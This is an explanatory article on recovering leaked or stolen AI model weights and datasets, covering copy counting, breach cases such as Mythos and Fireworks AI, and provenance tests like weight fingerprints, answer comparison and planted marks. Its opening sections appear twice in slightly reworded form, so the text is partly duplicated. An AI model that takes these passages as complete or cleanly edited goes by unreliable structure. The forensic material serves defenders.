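# Retrieving leaked or stolen AI model weights and training data

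## What can be got back once files have been copied

Retrieving leaked or stolen AI models and training data means looking for copies, asking websites to take down public ones, suing or reporting the people who hold them, sometimes paying for a promise of deletion, and then trying to limit the harm from whatever copies remain. The owner usually still has the original files, so getting them back is almost never the problem.

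### Weights and datasets as files

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that represent what the model knows (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). The program that runs them is short by comparison and often public. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, describes the weights as effectively a single computer file somewhere in the developer's lab. Developers tend to split the weights into several files, but a folder of thirty files is as easy to copy as a single file.

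A model file's size is roughly the number of weights times the bytes used to store each one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, has about 120 billion weights, so it would take up 240 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, a common precision. Quantising the model, which means storing its weights at lower precision, could shrink it to 60 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, and a quantised model usually answers nearly as well. The smaller gpt-oss-20b would be 40 gigabytes or 10 at the same two precisions. A model with a trillion weights would need about 2 terabytes at two bytes each, which still fits on one portable drive. An ordinary one-gigabit office connection can move 240 gigabytes in a little over half an hour.

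Training data varies much more in size. A trillion words of plain English, at about six characters a word including the space, takes up 6 terabytes, and the text collections behind large models run to trillions of words. A set of human feedback can be as small as half a gigabyte, for 100,000 graded answers of 5,000 characters each, though people had to be paid to write every grade. Unlike with weights, anyone can read a dataset. In October 2026, attackers got into a storage area belonging to Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, and copied old records of coding sessions that the company was free to use for training. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that some of those records contained unprotected passwords for other systems, which the attackers used. Source code, the human-written instructions around a model, is usually far smaller than weights or training data.

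The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Certified Safe* concludes that obtaining the weights is functionally the same as having trained the model, without the expense. That is roughly right for using the stolen model today, but it slightly overstates what a thief gains. The thief still needs expensive hardware to run a large model, and does not get the training code, the data or the people who could build the next one.

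Copying a file leaves the original on the owner's disk. Unless the thief also wipes or encrypts the original, the owner can carry on as before, possibly without noticing. The owner is no longer the only one who has the file, and the thief can't undo that by sending a copy back. So retrieving weights or datasets has to mean eliminating other people's copies.

### Degrees of retrieval

Copies can be eliminated to three different degrees, which press reports often confuse. *Removal* means that nobody can still reach a copy at a given public address. It doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. *Attested deletion* means that a holder says it has destroyed its copies. *Verified deletion* means that someone other than the holder has inspected the holder's devices and accounts and found no remaining copy. This is much better evidence, although inspectors can only search the devices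 they know about.

*Full retrieval* means that no copy remains outside the owner's control. *Partial retrieval* means that some copies are gone and others remain, or may remain. An owner cannot check every disk in the world, so they can only infer full retrieval from indirect evidence. They need access logs that show who downloaded the file, verified deletion by each of those people, and some reason to think that none of them passed it on before deleting it. If any of this is missing, the accurate description is partial retrieval, even if no copy ever turns up again.

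Getting most copies of a leaked file deleted is much easier than getting all of them deleted. Suppose *n* people hold a file, and each deletes it with probability 0.9, independently of the others. On average, 90% of the copies are deleted, whatever *n* is. But the chance that every copy is deleted is 0.9ⁿ, which is 35% for 10 holders and 0.5% for 50. For an even chance that all 50 holders delete the file, each would have to do so with a probability of about 98.6%.

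The independence assumption does a lot of work here, and it is often false. Holders read the same news and fear the same lawsuit. At one extreme they all act alike, so that either everybody deletes or nobody does, and the chance of full retrieval is 90% however many there are. A milder case is probably closer to life. Say there is an 80% chance that the owner's legal threat is credible, in which case each holder deletes with probability 0.99, and a 20% chance that it is not, in which case each deletes with probability 0.54. The average is still 0.9, but the odds for the whole group look quite different:

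| Holders | Copies expected to survive | Chance that none survives, if holders act independently | Same, if they respond to a shared legal threat | Same, if they all act alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 1 | 35% | 72% | 90% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.5% | 48% | 90% |

Dependence between collectors' decisions can also make full retrieval less likely. If ten collectors agree that one of them, chosen at random, will always keep an archive copy, each still deletes with probability 0.9, but full retrieval is impossible. Something like this may happen when a removal demand draws attention to a file and prompts people to save it.

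The sum also treats *n* as fixed and known. If someone posts a surviving copy, it can become a thousand new ones in an afternoon, so eliminating 90% of the copies may reduce the danger by less than 90%. For a leak with many holders, I think this matters more than the exact percentages.

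## What can be got back once files have been copied

When AI models or training data are leaked or stolen, the owner usually still has the files, so it almost never needs to get them back. Retrieval means dealing with the copies. The owner looks for them, asks websites to take public ones down, sues or reports the people who hold them, sometimes pays for a promise of deletion, and then tries to limit the harm from whatever is left.

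### Weights and datasets as files

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, describes these as the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that represent what the model knows. The program that runs them is short by comparison, and often public. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, describes the weights as essentially a single computer file somewhere in the developer's lab. In practice developers tend to split the weights into several files, but a folder of thirty files is as easy to copy as a single file.

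A model file's size is roughly the number of weights times the bytes each one takes up. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, has about 120 billion weights, so it takes up about 240 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, a common precision, or 60 at half a byte. A copy at reduced precision is called a quantised model, and it usually answers nearly as well. The smaller gpt-oss-20b takes up about 40 gigabytes or 10 at the same precisions. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes each, which still fits on one portable drive. A one-gigabit office connection can move 240 gigabytes in a little over half an hour.

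Training data varies much more in size. A trillion words of plain English, at about six characters a word including the space, takes up 6 terabytes, and the text collections behind large models run to trillions of words. A set of human feedback can be as small as half a gigabyte for 100,000 graded answers of 5,000 characters each, though the owner had to pay people for every grade. Unlike weights, datasets are also files that anyone can read. In October 2026 attackers broke into a storage area belonging to Cursor, which makes AI coding software, and copied old records of coding sessions that the company was free to use for training. According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, some of those records contained unprotected credentials for other systems, which the attackers used. Source code, the human-written instructions around a model, is a separate kind of file and usually far smaller.

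The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Certified Safe* treats access to the weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model, without the expense. This is about right for using that one model, but a thief still needs expensive hardware to run a large model and does not get the training code, the data or the people who could build the next one.

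Copying model weights or a dataset leaves the original on the owner's disk. Unless the thief also wipes or encrypts the original, the owner can carry on as before, possibly without noticing the theft, but is no longer the only one with the file. Sending the copy back would give the owner something they already have, so retrieval has to mean eliminating other people's copies.

### Degrees of retrieval

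*Removal* means that a copy is no longer available at a given public address. It doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. *Attested deletion* means that a holder says it has destroyed its copies. *Verified deletion* means that someone else has inspected the holder's devices and accounts and found no copies. This is much better evidence than the holder's word, but inspectors can search only the devices they know about.

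*Full retrieval* means that no copy remains outside the owner's control. *Partial retrieval* means that some copies are gone and others remain, or may remain. An owner can't confirm full retrieval directly, because that would require checking every disk in the world. The owner can only infer it from access logs that show who downloaded the file, verified deletion by each of those people, and some reason to think that none of them passed it on before deleting it. If any of this evidence is missing, "partial retrieval" is the accurate description, even if no copy ever turns up again.

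When many people hold a leaked file, getting most copies deleted is much easier than getting every copy deleted. Suppose *n* people each hold a copy, and each deletes it with probability 0.9, independently of the others. On average, 90% of the copies are deleted, whatever *n* is, but the chance that all of them are deleted is 0.9ⁿ. That is 35% with 10 holders and 0.5% with 50. For an even chance that all 50 holders delete their copies, each would need to do so with a probability of about 98.6%.

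The independence assumption does a lot of work here, and it is often false. Holders read the same news and fear the same lawsuit. At one extreme they all act alike, so that either everybody deletes or nobody does, and the chance of full retrieval is 90% however many there are. A milder case is probably closer to life. Say there is an 80% chance that holders find the owner's legal threat credible, in which case each deletes with probability 0.99, and a 20% chance that they do not, in which case each deletes with probability 0.54. The average is still 0.9, but the odds for the whole group change:

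| Holders | Copies expected to survive | Chance that none survives: holders act independently | Holders respond to a shared legal threat | Holders all act alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 1 | 35% | 72% | 90% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.5% | 48% | 90% |

Dependence between holders' decisions can also lower the chance of full retrieval. If ten collectors agree that one of them, chosen at random, will always keep an archive copy, each still deletes with probability 0.9, but the chance of full retrieval is zero. A removal demand may have a similar effect if it makes a file famous and prompts people to save it.

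The sum also treats *n* as fixed and known. If someone posts a surviving copy, it can become a thousand new ones in an afternoon, so eliminating 90% of the copies does not necessarily reduce the danger by 90%.

### Who has the copies

The number of holders, and whether the owner can reach them, depends mostly on how the files got out. Files are leaked when someone with permission to hold them releases them or when they get out by accident, and stolen when someone without that permission copies them. The owner's options depend more on who has the files now than on whether they were leaked or stolen.

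In a public leak, anyone can download the files, and the number of people with copies is unknown and growing. Meta's LLaMA model spread this way in 2023 by torrent, where downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so no single host can remove it. Bengio and colleagues, writing about models that developers release on purpose, say there is no way to roll back all existing copies once the weights are available for download. The same is true of a leak. They also say that removal helps somewhat, because when sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face take a model down, many casual users with bad intentions never find a copy, though motivated ones still can.

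Full retrieval is a realistic aim if a known holder has the files and has not passed them on. A known holder is an identified person or organisation, typically an employee, contractor or customer, whom the owner can reach through a contract or a court. There may be only one such holder, and there may be a laptop to inspect.

Extortion groups steal files so they can charge the owner for keeping them secret or deleting them. The owner can talk to the group but usually cannot identify its members or inspect anything they own, so the most it can buy is a statement from professional thieves that they have deleted the files. The thieves have a commercial reason to keep their word, since a group known to cheat will find it harder to collect from its next victim, but how strong this incentive is remains an empirical question.

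The last situation is theft by a state, or by any other thief who stays hidden. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) list the theft of a powerful model's weights by a foreign actor among three emergencies the US government should prepare for. They advise protecting weights before sufficiently capable systems exist, because a leak or theft could significantly undermine the government's ability to respond. There may be just one holder, which helps in the arithmetic above, but the probability that this holder deletes anything is close to zero. The owner also may not know that the theft happened.

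Cases can move from one of these situations to another, nearly always a worse one. An extortion group that isn't paid may publish the files, and a departing employee may post them. Once the files are public, nobody has a method for restricting them to a few known holders again.

### Misuse and imitation without a stolen file

Some incidents that the press describes as leaks involve no copied weights. Most leading companies host their models, so users send requests to the company's computers and get answers back without receiving the weights. Someone who breaks into such a service can use the model for as long as the login works.

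Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known case. In April 2026 Anthropic offered it to about 40 companies and withheld it from everyone else because it was good at finding software flaws. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day it was announced. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* explains that one of them had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models for an outside company. The group guessed the model's online location using details from a breach at the AI-training startup Mercor. They seem to have done little with the model, and The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* mentions simple websites built as tests.

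*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on 23 April that the group still had access. Although the headline says "leaked", none of these reports describes the weights leaving Anthropic's computers, and Anthropic said it had no evidence of access beyond the outside vendor's environment. To end an incident like this, the company has to close the right accounts. The group would keep any answers it had saved but could not ask the model anything new.

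A host can withdraw access to a model from some users and not others, which no owner can do with a downloaded file. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that when a US export order shut down other versions of Mythos in June 2026, some early testers, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, kept their access to the preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access.

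The other boundary case is imitation, which researchers call distillation. An imitator puts many questions to a hosted model, saves the answers and trains a different model on them. The owner may well have a complaint, since its terms of use may forbid this, and it can close the imitator's accounts to stop further collection. But the new weights came from the imitator's own training, so there is no copy of the owner's weights to delete. A derivative model, by contrast, is made by further training, merging or compressing the owner's actual weights. If those weights were stolen, retrieval has to cover the derivative too.

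### The public record on stolen weights

Bengio and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, there were no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft. This is consistent with the LLaMA case, because Meta had given the weights to outside researchers and their later spread was a leak in the sense above rather than a theft.

The words "confirmed" and "publicly documented" also narrow the claim. Anyone can see a public leak, but a state that copies weights quietly has every reason to leave no record, and a company that discovers such a theft has few reasons to announce it. The absence of known cases is therefore decent evidence that thieves have not been posting frontier models online, but weak evidence against concealed theft. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. David Lindner, a security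 executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed about Mythos, went further and said that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had too. He was guessing about access to the model, which tells us little about where the weights are.

The closest thing to a confirmed theft since then happened in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two intrusions. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October, and investigators blamed a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. In the second, attackers broke into an outside cloud provider and used it on 24 October to reach Fireworks' development machines. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, says the attackers gained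 access to tens of thousands of files.

Fireworks at first said it had found no evidence of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. It later acknowledged an "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* and Inc. Russia both report that the updated notice lists model weights and datasets among the compromised material.

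This does not settle the question, because "compromised" and "impact" can mean either that somebody copied the weights or that somebody was able to, and none of these reports explicitly states that anyone took copies. The weights also belonged to Fireworks' customers. Since the company's business is running open models, many of them may have been customised versions of models that anyone can download, in which case the loss would matter to the customers but be far less serious than the theft of a frontier model. Still, this case provides the best grounds for revising the December 2025 statement.

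The evidence that attackers copied datasets is firmer. Cursor has confirmed that they used a key stolen from Fireworks to copy its old session records. Notion, a maker of workplace software, disconnected from Fireworks after the breach and deleted all the data it kept there, according to Greig. This protects Notion's data from future intruders at Fireworks, but it cannot delete any copies the attackers had already made.

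## Finding copies and proving what they are

When an owner suspects a leak or theft, the sensible order is to preserve the logs, establish which files left and when, list everyone who had access, search for copies, and test whatever turns up. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) borrows a similar sequence from cybersecurity for developers whose released models turn out to be dangerous. Most of its remedies, such as blocking users or shutting a model down, work only while the developer controls access.

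### The owner's own records

The owner should start by copying the logs and disks to somewhere the intruder can't reach, before cleaning anything up. Many systems overwrite their logs after a few weeks or months, and wiping and rebuilding the affected machines, which is the natural reaction to a break-in, destroys whatever traces the intruder left.

File-access logs show which account opened which files, and network logs show how much data went out. Investigators need to compare the two. If an intruder's account read a 240-gigabyte model but only 3 gigabytes left the network that week, the whole model did not go out by that route, even in heavily quantised form. If 250 gigabytes left overnight, the owner should assume the model was taken. Missing logs leave the question open, so there is reason to be wary when a company says early on that it has found no evidence of a theft, as Fireworks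 AI did.

The list of people with access should include employees, contractors, outside testers, cloud providers and automated accounts, plus every customer or researcher who received the files legitimately. These are the suspects in a leak, and the list is also the owner's best way to estimate how many copies existed before anyone posted one.

### Where copies turn up

The easiest places to search are model hubs, websites where people publish weights for others to download. The largest, Hugging Face, had about 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). Uploaders can name the model that theirs is based on, but nobody checks what they enter, and more than 60% of the models list no parent. A search by name will therefore find only copies whose uploaders didn't take care to hide the source.

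Bin Adil and Aamir built a free tool that compares models by their weights. It reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical 15-gigabyte model, which takes about two minutes. At that rate, one connection would need 11 years to check the whole site, and a hundred would need 40 days. An owner can work much faster by first reading each file's header, a few kilobytes that list the names and shapes of the model's parts, and skipping any model with the wrong shapes. This will miss restructured copies, but it makes checking every new upload practical.

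The search engines on code hosts such as GitHub are good at finding source code and small datasets if the owner searches for distinctive lines or internal project names. Torrents are also fairly easy to check, because a torrent's description file lists the names and sizes of the shared files, along with a short code computed from each piece. The owner can compare this listing with its own files without downloading the shared files themselves. The owner can also join the group of computers exchanging the pieces and record their internet addresses. This gives a minimum number of holders, since people who finished earlier and disconnected don't appear. Many of the addresses will belong to privacy services.

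Copies are harder to find and verify on marketplaces and criminal forums. Sellers usually post a sample to attract buyers, and the owner can test it. But the better forums admit members by invitation, and some sellers are offering an old leak under a new name or have nothing to sell. Copies on hosted services are even harder to verify. If a company runs stolen weights behind a paid chatbot, the owner can only ask the chatbot questions and study its answers.

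Searches can't reach private disks, companies' closed networks or government computers, so finding nothing is weak evidence that nothing was copied. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody copied its model, a 20% chance that a thief would post it publicly, and a 95% chance that the owner would find a public posting. Finding nothing should then lower its estimate from 50% to about 45%.

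### Exact copies

Once a candidate turns up, the owner has four main ways to test it, and they differ in what they need and what they survive:

| Test | What the tester needs | After fine-tuning | After quantisation | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | The suspect file, or a published hash of it | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Comparing weights | Both sets of weights | Usually works | Usually works | Often works, and can estimate each parent's share |
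| Comparing answers | The owner's model, and access to question the suspect | Usually works if the changes are modest | Usually works | Often works |
| Planted mark | A mark that the owner put in before the copy left | Usually works | Usually works | Depends on the mark |

Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller set of data, and merging means blending the weights of several models into one.

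A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single bit gives an unrelated one. The chance that two different files share a code by accident is about one in 10⁷⁷, so a match shows that the files are identical. Hashing 240 gigabytes takes minutes. The owner should hash every file before anything goes missing, because a dated list of hashes is much harder to dispute than one made after the accusation.

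Searching by file hash misses altered copies. The hash changes if someone quantises or fine-tunes the model, or even if they only convert it to another format or split the same weights into a different number of files. Hashing each block of weights separately solves the problem of splitting but little else. A match also doesn't show who took the file, because if a developer sent identical copies to fifty testers, all fifty have the same hash.

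### Comparing weights

Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have almost nothing in common weight by weight, even if they share a design and the same data. Fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly. HuRef, an early fingerprinting method from 2024, relied on this. The simplest version of the idea treats each model's weights as one long list and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they are identical apart from scale and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir got 0.998 when they compared the model Mistral-7B with a roughly four-bit copy, and 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. Quantisation defeats every hash but hardly affects this test. At four bits and below, the test still identifies the right parent but can't distinguish a quantised copy from a lightly fine-tuned one.

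A similarity score needs a baseline, because it's not obvious how high a score indicates copying. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) derives one from the arbitrary order of a neural network's hidden units, the small calculating elements that number in the thousands in each layer. Training from a different random start could just as easily have produced the same units in another order. If the suspect model is independent of the owner's, the owner's model should resemble it no more with its units in their real order than with them shuffled.

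The tester therefore shuffles the units of the owner's model T times, measures each version's similarity to the suspect, and sees where the real ordering ranks. The p-value, meaning the chance that an independent model would do at least this well by luck, is

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as similar) / (T + 1).

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. A faster version of the test can return far smaller p-values. It pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, checks whether the pairing preserves the original order, and combines the results across layers.

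Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama-7B, which make 210 pairs, 69 of them related. Their tests identified all 69. In the faster version, the related pairs had p-values at or below 10⁻³⁰⁷, about the smallest number a computer ordinarily stores. One of the related models, Llemma, was trained on another 750 billion tokens (words or word fragments), more than a third of what Meta originally used for Llama 2. The test also showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2-70B, whereas two unrelated models of the same size had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54.

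They also checked for false alarms in the case most likely to produce them. They trained two models of the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the data order, and ran four tests at four stages of training. One of the sixteen p-values fell below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce, and at 0.027 it was still far above 10⁻³⁰⁷.

This method would be useful in a dispute because its guarantee against false positives depends on how the owner trained its own model and requires nothing of the suspect model, whose holder may be lying. A second version, which compares internal activity, would also be useful because it works on models of different designs. It lacks the exact guarantee, but its results on 141 independent pairs were distributed much like real p-values, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B went into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

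Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, can often get a p-value from the embedding table alone. This is the part of a model that stores a list of numbers for each token. They take the tokens that both models share, find the rotation that best lines up one table with the other, and measure how close that rotation comes to a plain one-to-one pairing of the columns. If each list has d numbers and the agreement score is t, they put the chance of scoring so high by luck at

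p = d! · e^(−t²/2).

The formula includes a factorial because the test picks the best of d! possible pairings. For d = 4,096, a perfect match scores 4,096, and by this formula any score much above 245 is too high to be chance. The test can therefore still detect a derivative that has changed a lot from its parent.

On LeaFBench, a benchmark of related and unrelated models, their method found every derivative at a 1% false-positive rate (one unrelated pair in a hundred wrongly flagged). HuRef found 94.3%, and REEF, which runs both models and compares their internal activity, found 63.4%.

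Tests like REEF depend heavily on what they measure. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists the choice of test inputs among their weak points, along with fine-tuning, merging and distillation. *FNF* (2026) reports that CKA, a popular similarity measure that REEF uses, gives high scores to clearly unrelated models. CKA itself may not be the problem, though, because *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to how a model's attention shifts between two nearly identical prompts and gets scores above 0.98 for derivatives and below 0.22 for unrelated families.

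Merged models need an extra step. Most merging methods roughly average the parents' weights, giving α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where x₁, x₂ and so on are the parents and the shares α add up to 1. The parents are often nearly identical because they were fine-tuned from the same base, so a direct estimate of the shares is mostly noise. Bin Adil and Aamir first subtract the base from the merged model and from each parent, then estimate the shares from the differences. For Monarch-7B, whose maker had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, they recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. Their tool still labelled the result ambiguous, because the combination of parents did not fit enough better than a single parent to rule out an ordinary fine-tune. The tool also needs a list of candidate parents. An owner who suspects that its own model was used can include that model but must guess the others.

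Their main benchmark was small. The tool found the right parent for all 13 derived models and raised no false alarms on 107 wrong pairings. With zero errors in 107, the true error rate could still be up to about 2.8%, which would mean some 80,000 false accusations across a site of 2.9 million repositories. Bin Adil and Aamir say the result means only "no errors at this scale", and they set the threshold on the view that a false accusation is worse than a miss. Outside the scored set, the tool missed at least one derived model, returning "no match" for SOLAR-10.7B, an openly documented enlargement of a smaller model. *FNF* describes a method that detects SOLAR's origin.

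Nearly all of these figures come from models whose makers were not trying to hide the models' origins. Adaptive adversaries have defeated many fingerprints that researchers had thought robust.

### The Pangu dispute

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model that it said it had trained itself. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building it from Qwen2.5-14B, a model by Alibaba. The accusation was of plagiarism rather than theft of a file, since anyone could download Qwen. The main evidence was a weight fingerprint.

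*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares language models using the four attention matrices in each layer, which control how a model draws on earlier words. For each matrix, the paper computes the standard deviation of the weights, which measures how spread out they are. Plotting this from the first layer to the last gives four curves per model, which are rescaled and correlated with another model's curves. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Among twelve models, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

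They also had a plausible mechanism. Pangu is a mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the model process each word. Developers can make one by copying and extending an ordinary model, a method called upcycling. Alibaba had openly done this with an earlier Qwen model, and the curves had stayed similar.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). zhangxinyue (2025) reported that the accusers had also found the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code. Huawei replied that it had used some open-source code and labelled it as the licences require, according to Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower*. This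 explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out copying. A team can reuse another company's code and still train its own weights, so the copyright line is consistent with both accounts.

The witnesses were not much help. The analysis's unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, and someone claiming to work on Pangu then posted a statement backing the charge. The analysis disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis. Anyone with the skills and hardware could have tried, since both models were public, but there was no institution whose answer both sides would accept.

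The HonestAGI fingerprint has a mixed record. On LeaFBench it found 99.2% of derivatives at a 1% false-positive rate. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) tested it on a harder set of more than 110 pairs of models, sorted into those with separate origins, those from the same series but of different sizes, and those with a shared base. The fingerprint correctly gave high scores to the shared-base pairs, but its scores for the other two groups overlapped, so some models from different companies looked as similar as models from the same series. Their own measure, which uses the total magnitude of each layer's weights, separated the groups better.

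A correlation of 0.927 is also less precise than it looks. Each curve has only a few dozen points, one per layer, and these aren't fully independent because neighbouring layers tend to have similar values. Few known derivatives resemble the alleged one. According to Huawei's documentation, Pangu was trained on 13 trillion tokens, about seventeen times as many as Llemma's further training used.

The match justified suspicion but was not proof. The accusers would have had stronger evidence from a weight test that returns a p-value and works on models with different vocabularies. Huawei could have pointed to copies of the model saved in the first days of training, which should show whether training began from random weights or from Qwen's.

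### Comparing answers

If a suspect model is available only as a hosted service, the owner can't inspect its weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that only requires sending prompts to the models. The tester gives the suspect and the owner's model the same random prompts, chosen so that the next word is hard to predict, and counts how often the two produce the same next token. The tester then compares the suspect in the same way with a set of unrelated control models. The test reports that the suspect is derived from the owner's model only if the suspect agrees with that model significantly more often than with every control, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

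They tested it on more than 600 models from Hugging Face with up to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80–90% of the real derivatives. In this test, it had to pick the parent from many candidates. The owner of a stolen model has an easier problem because they need to check for only one parent, and nearly all the reported matches were correct in that version.

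Accuracy fell as the number of prompts rose. More prompts make the test better at detecting similarity, but beyond some point much of the similarity left to detect does not come from copying. Suppose a suspect agrees with the owner's model on 33% of prompts and with the closest control on 30%. This gap is not statistically significant with 1,000 prompts (p = 0.07), but it is with 3,000 (p = 0.006), even though it may come from similar training data rather than copying. The choice of controls matters for the same reason. With only four random controls, accuracy fell to 55% on a set of general-purpose models, and below 10% on a more varied set that included medical and coding models.

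*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions instead. It selects questions to which the owner's model confidently gives the same wrong answer each time but an unrelated model does not. Shared mistakes are good evidence of common descent, as scholars who trace copied manuscripts have long known. On 40 such questions, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent 39 times. An unrelated model matched the parent 10 times, as expected from guessing among four options.

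In a test on 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related, Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. The related models included fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled versions. The Nikolić test found only 19.4% on the same pairs, mainly because the questions were in a chat format for many suspect models but not for the owner's model. When both sides used plain text, the Nikolić test was slightly better than Stemma at ranking pairs overall, but Stemma still found more of the related pairs at low false-positive rates.

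At a 1% false-positive rate, a positive result from Stemma is much more likely to be wrong in a broad search than in a trial where other evidence already points to the service. If an owner screens 10,000 hosted services, of which 10 run its stolen model, Stemma should flag about 9 of those 10 and about 100 innocent services, so 92% of the accusations would be false. If a former employee has already named one service, and the owner puts the chance that the tip is right at 50%, a positive result raises that chance to 99%. These figures support Zhang and colleagues' warning against using Stemma's scores as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement.

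Comparing answers, unlike comparing weights, also can't reliably distinguish a copied model from a distilled one, which may inherit the original's mistakes but none of its weights. Stemma counts a distilled model as related, while Zhu and colleagues count it as independent. A match on answers therefore can't prove that anybody copied a file, but it may be a good reason to ask a court for access to the weights, which would allow better tests.

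### Marks that name the leaker

The tests described so far can show which model a copy came from, but not whose copy leaked if fifty people legitimately had that model. That can be traced only if the owner gave each recipient a slightly different version, as film studios do with preview copies.

One way to mark copies of a model is to train each to give specific odd answers to a few secret questions, with a different set for each recipient. Suppose each copy has 10 such questions, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving any one of the expected answers. If six of the 10 still work after fine-tuning, the chance that an unrelated model would match that many is about 1 in 5 billion. Checking against the marks of fifty recipients raises the chance of a false match to about 1 in 100 million, which is still negligible and surely lower than the chance that the owner's records of who got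 which copy are wrong.

Yoon and colleagues call watermarks brittle, arguing in part that even brief further training can erase them. They mainly criticise marks in the text a model writes, which depend on subtle word frequencies. Marks planted in the model's weights seem to last better. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), planted marks still worked after quantisation, and most of the models kept them after fine-tuning on two common datasets, one of general instructions and one of medical conversations. Neither experiment tested the marks against someone who knew what to look for.

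Watermarking individual copies has been used outside the laboratory, as with Mistral's Miqu. However, the owner must mark each copy before handing it over, and an intruder who takes the master file gets one with no recipient's mark. Even when a mark identifies the copy, it doesn't establish who leaked it, since the recipient may have been hacked or may have a hundred employees with access to the same folder.

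### Tracing a dataset

Weight tests don't help with stolen training data. Zhu and colleagues treat two models trained on identical data as independent, which is right for their purposes. The owner of a dataset has to recognise copies of the files and, separately, show that someone has trained a model on them.

Hashing each record separately lets the owner recognise a sample that a seller has posted, even if the thief has reordered the file. But many datasets contain public web pages that other people have also collected, and matching those proves little. Records that exist nowhere else are much better evidence, and the owner can create some.

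A canary string is a long random sequence of characters placed in a dataset. Nobody would type it by chance, so a web search for it will turn up public copies whatever the files are called. Owners can also plant markers that look like ordinary records, such as an invented customer with an email address that the owner watches. If each recipient gets different markers, the owner can tell whose copy leaked. UK Biobank, a British health database, can similarly trace records to the research project that received them.

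The number of markers needed depends on how much of the data the owner expects to see. If one record in 1,000 is a marker, a sample of 500 records has a 39% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 5,000 has a 99% chance. Because markers are invented records, they also make the data slightly inaccurate, which hardly matters for chat transcripts but could matter a lot in a medical study.

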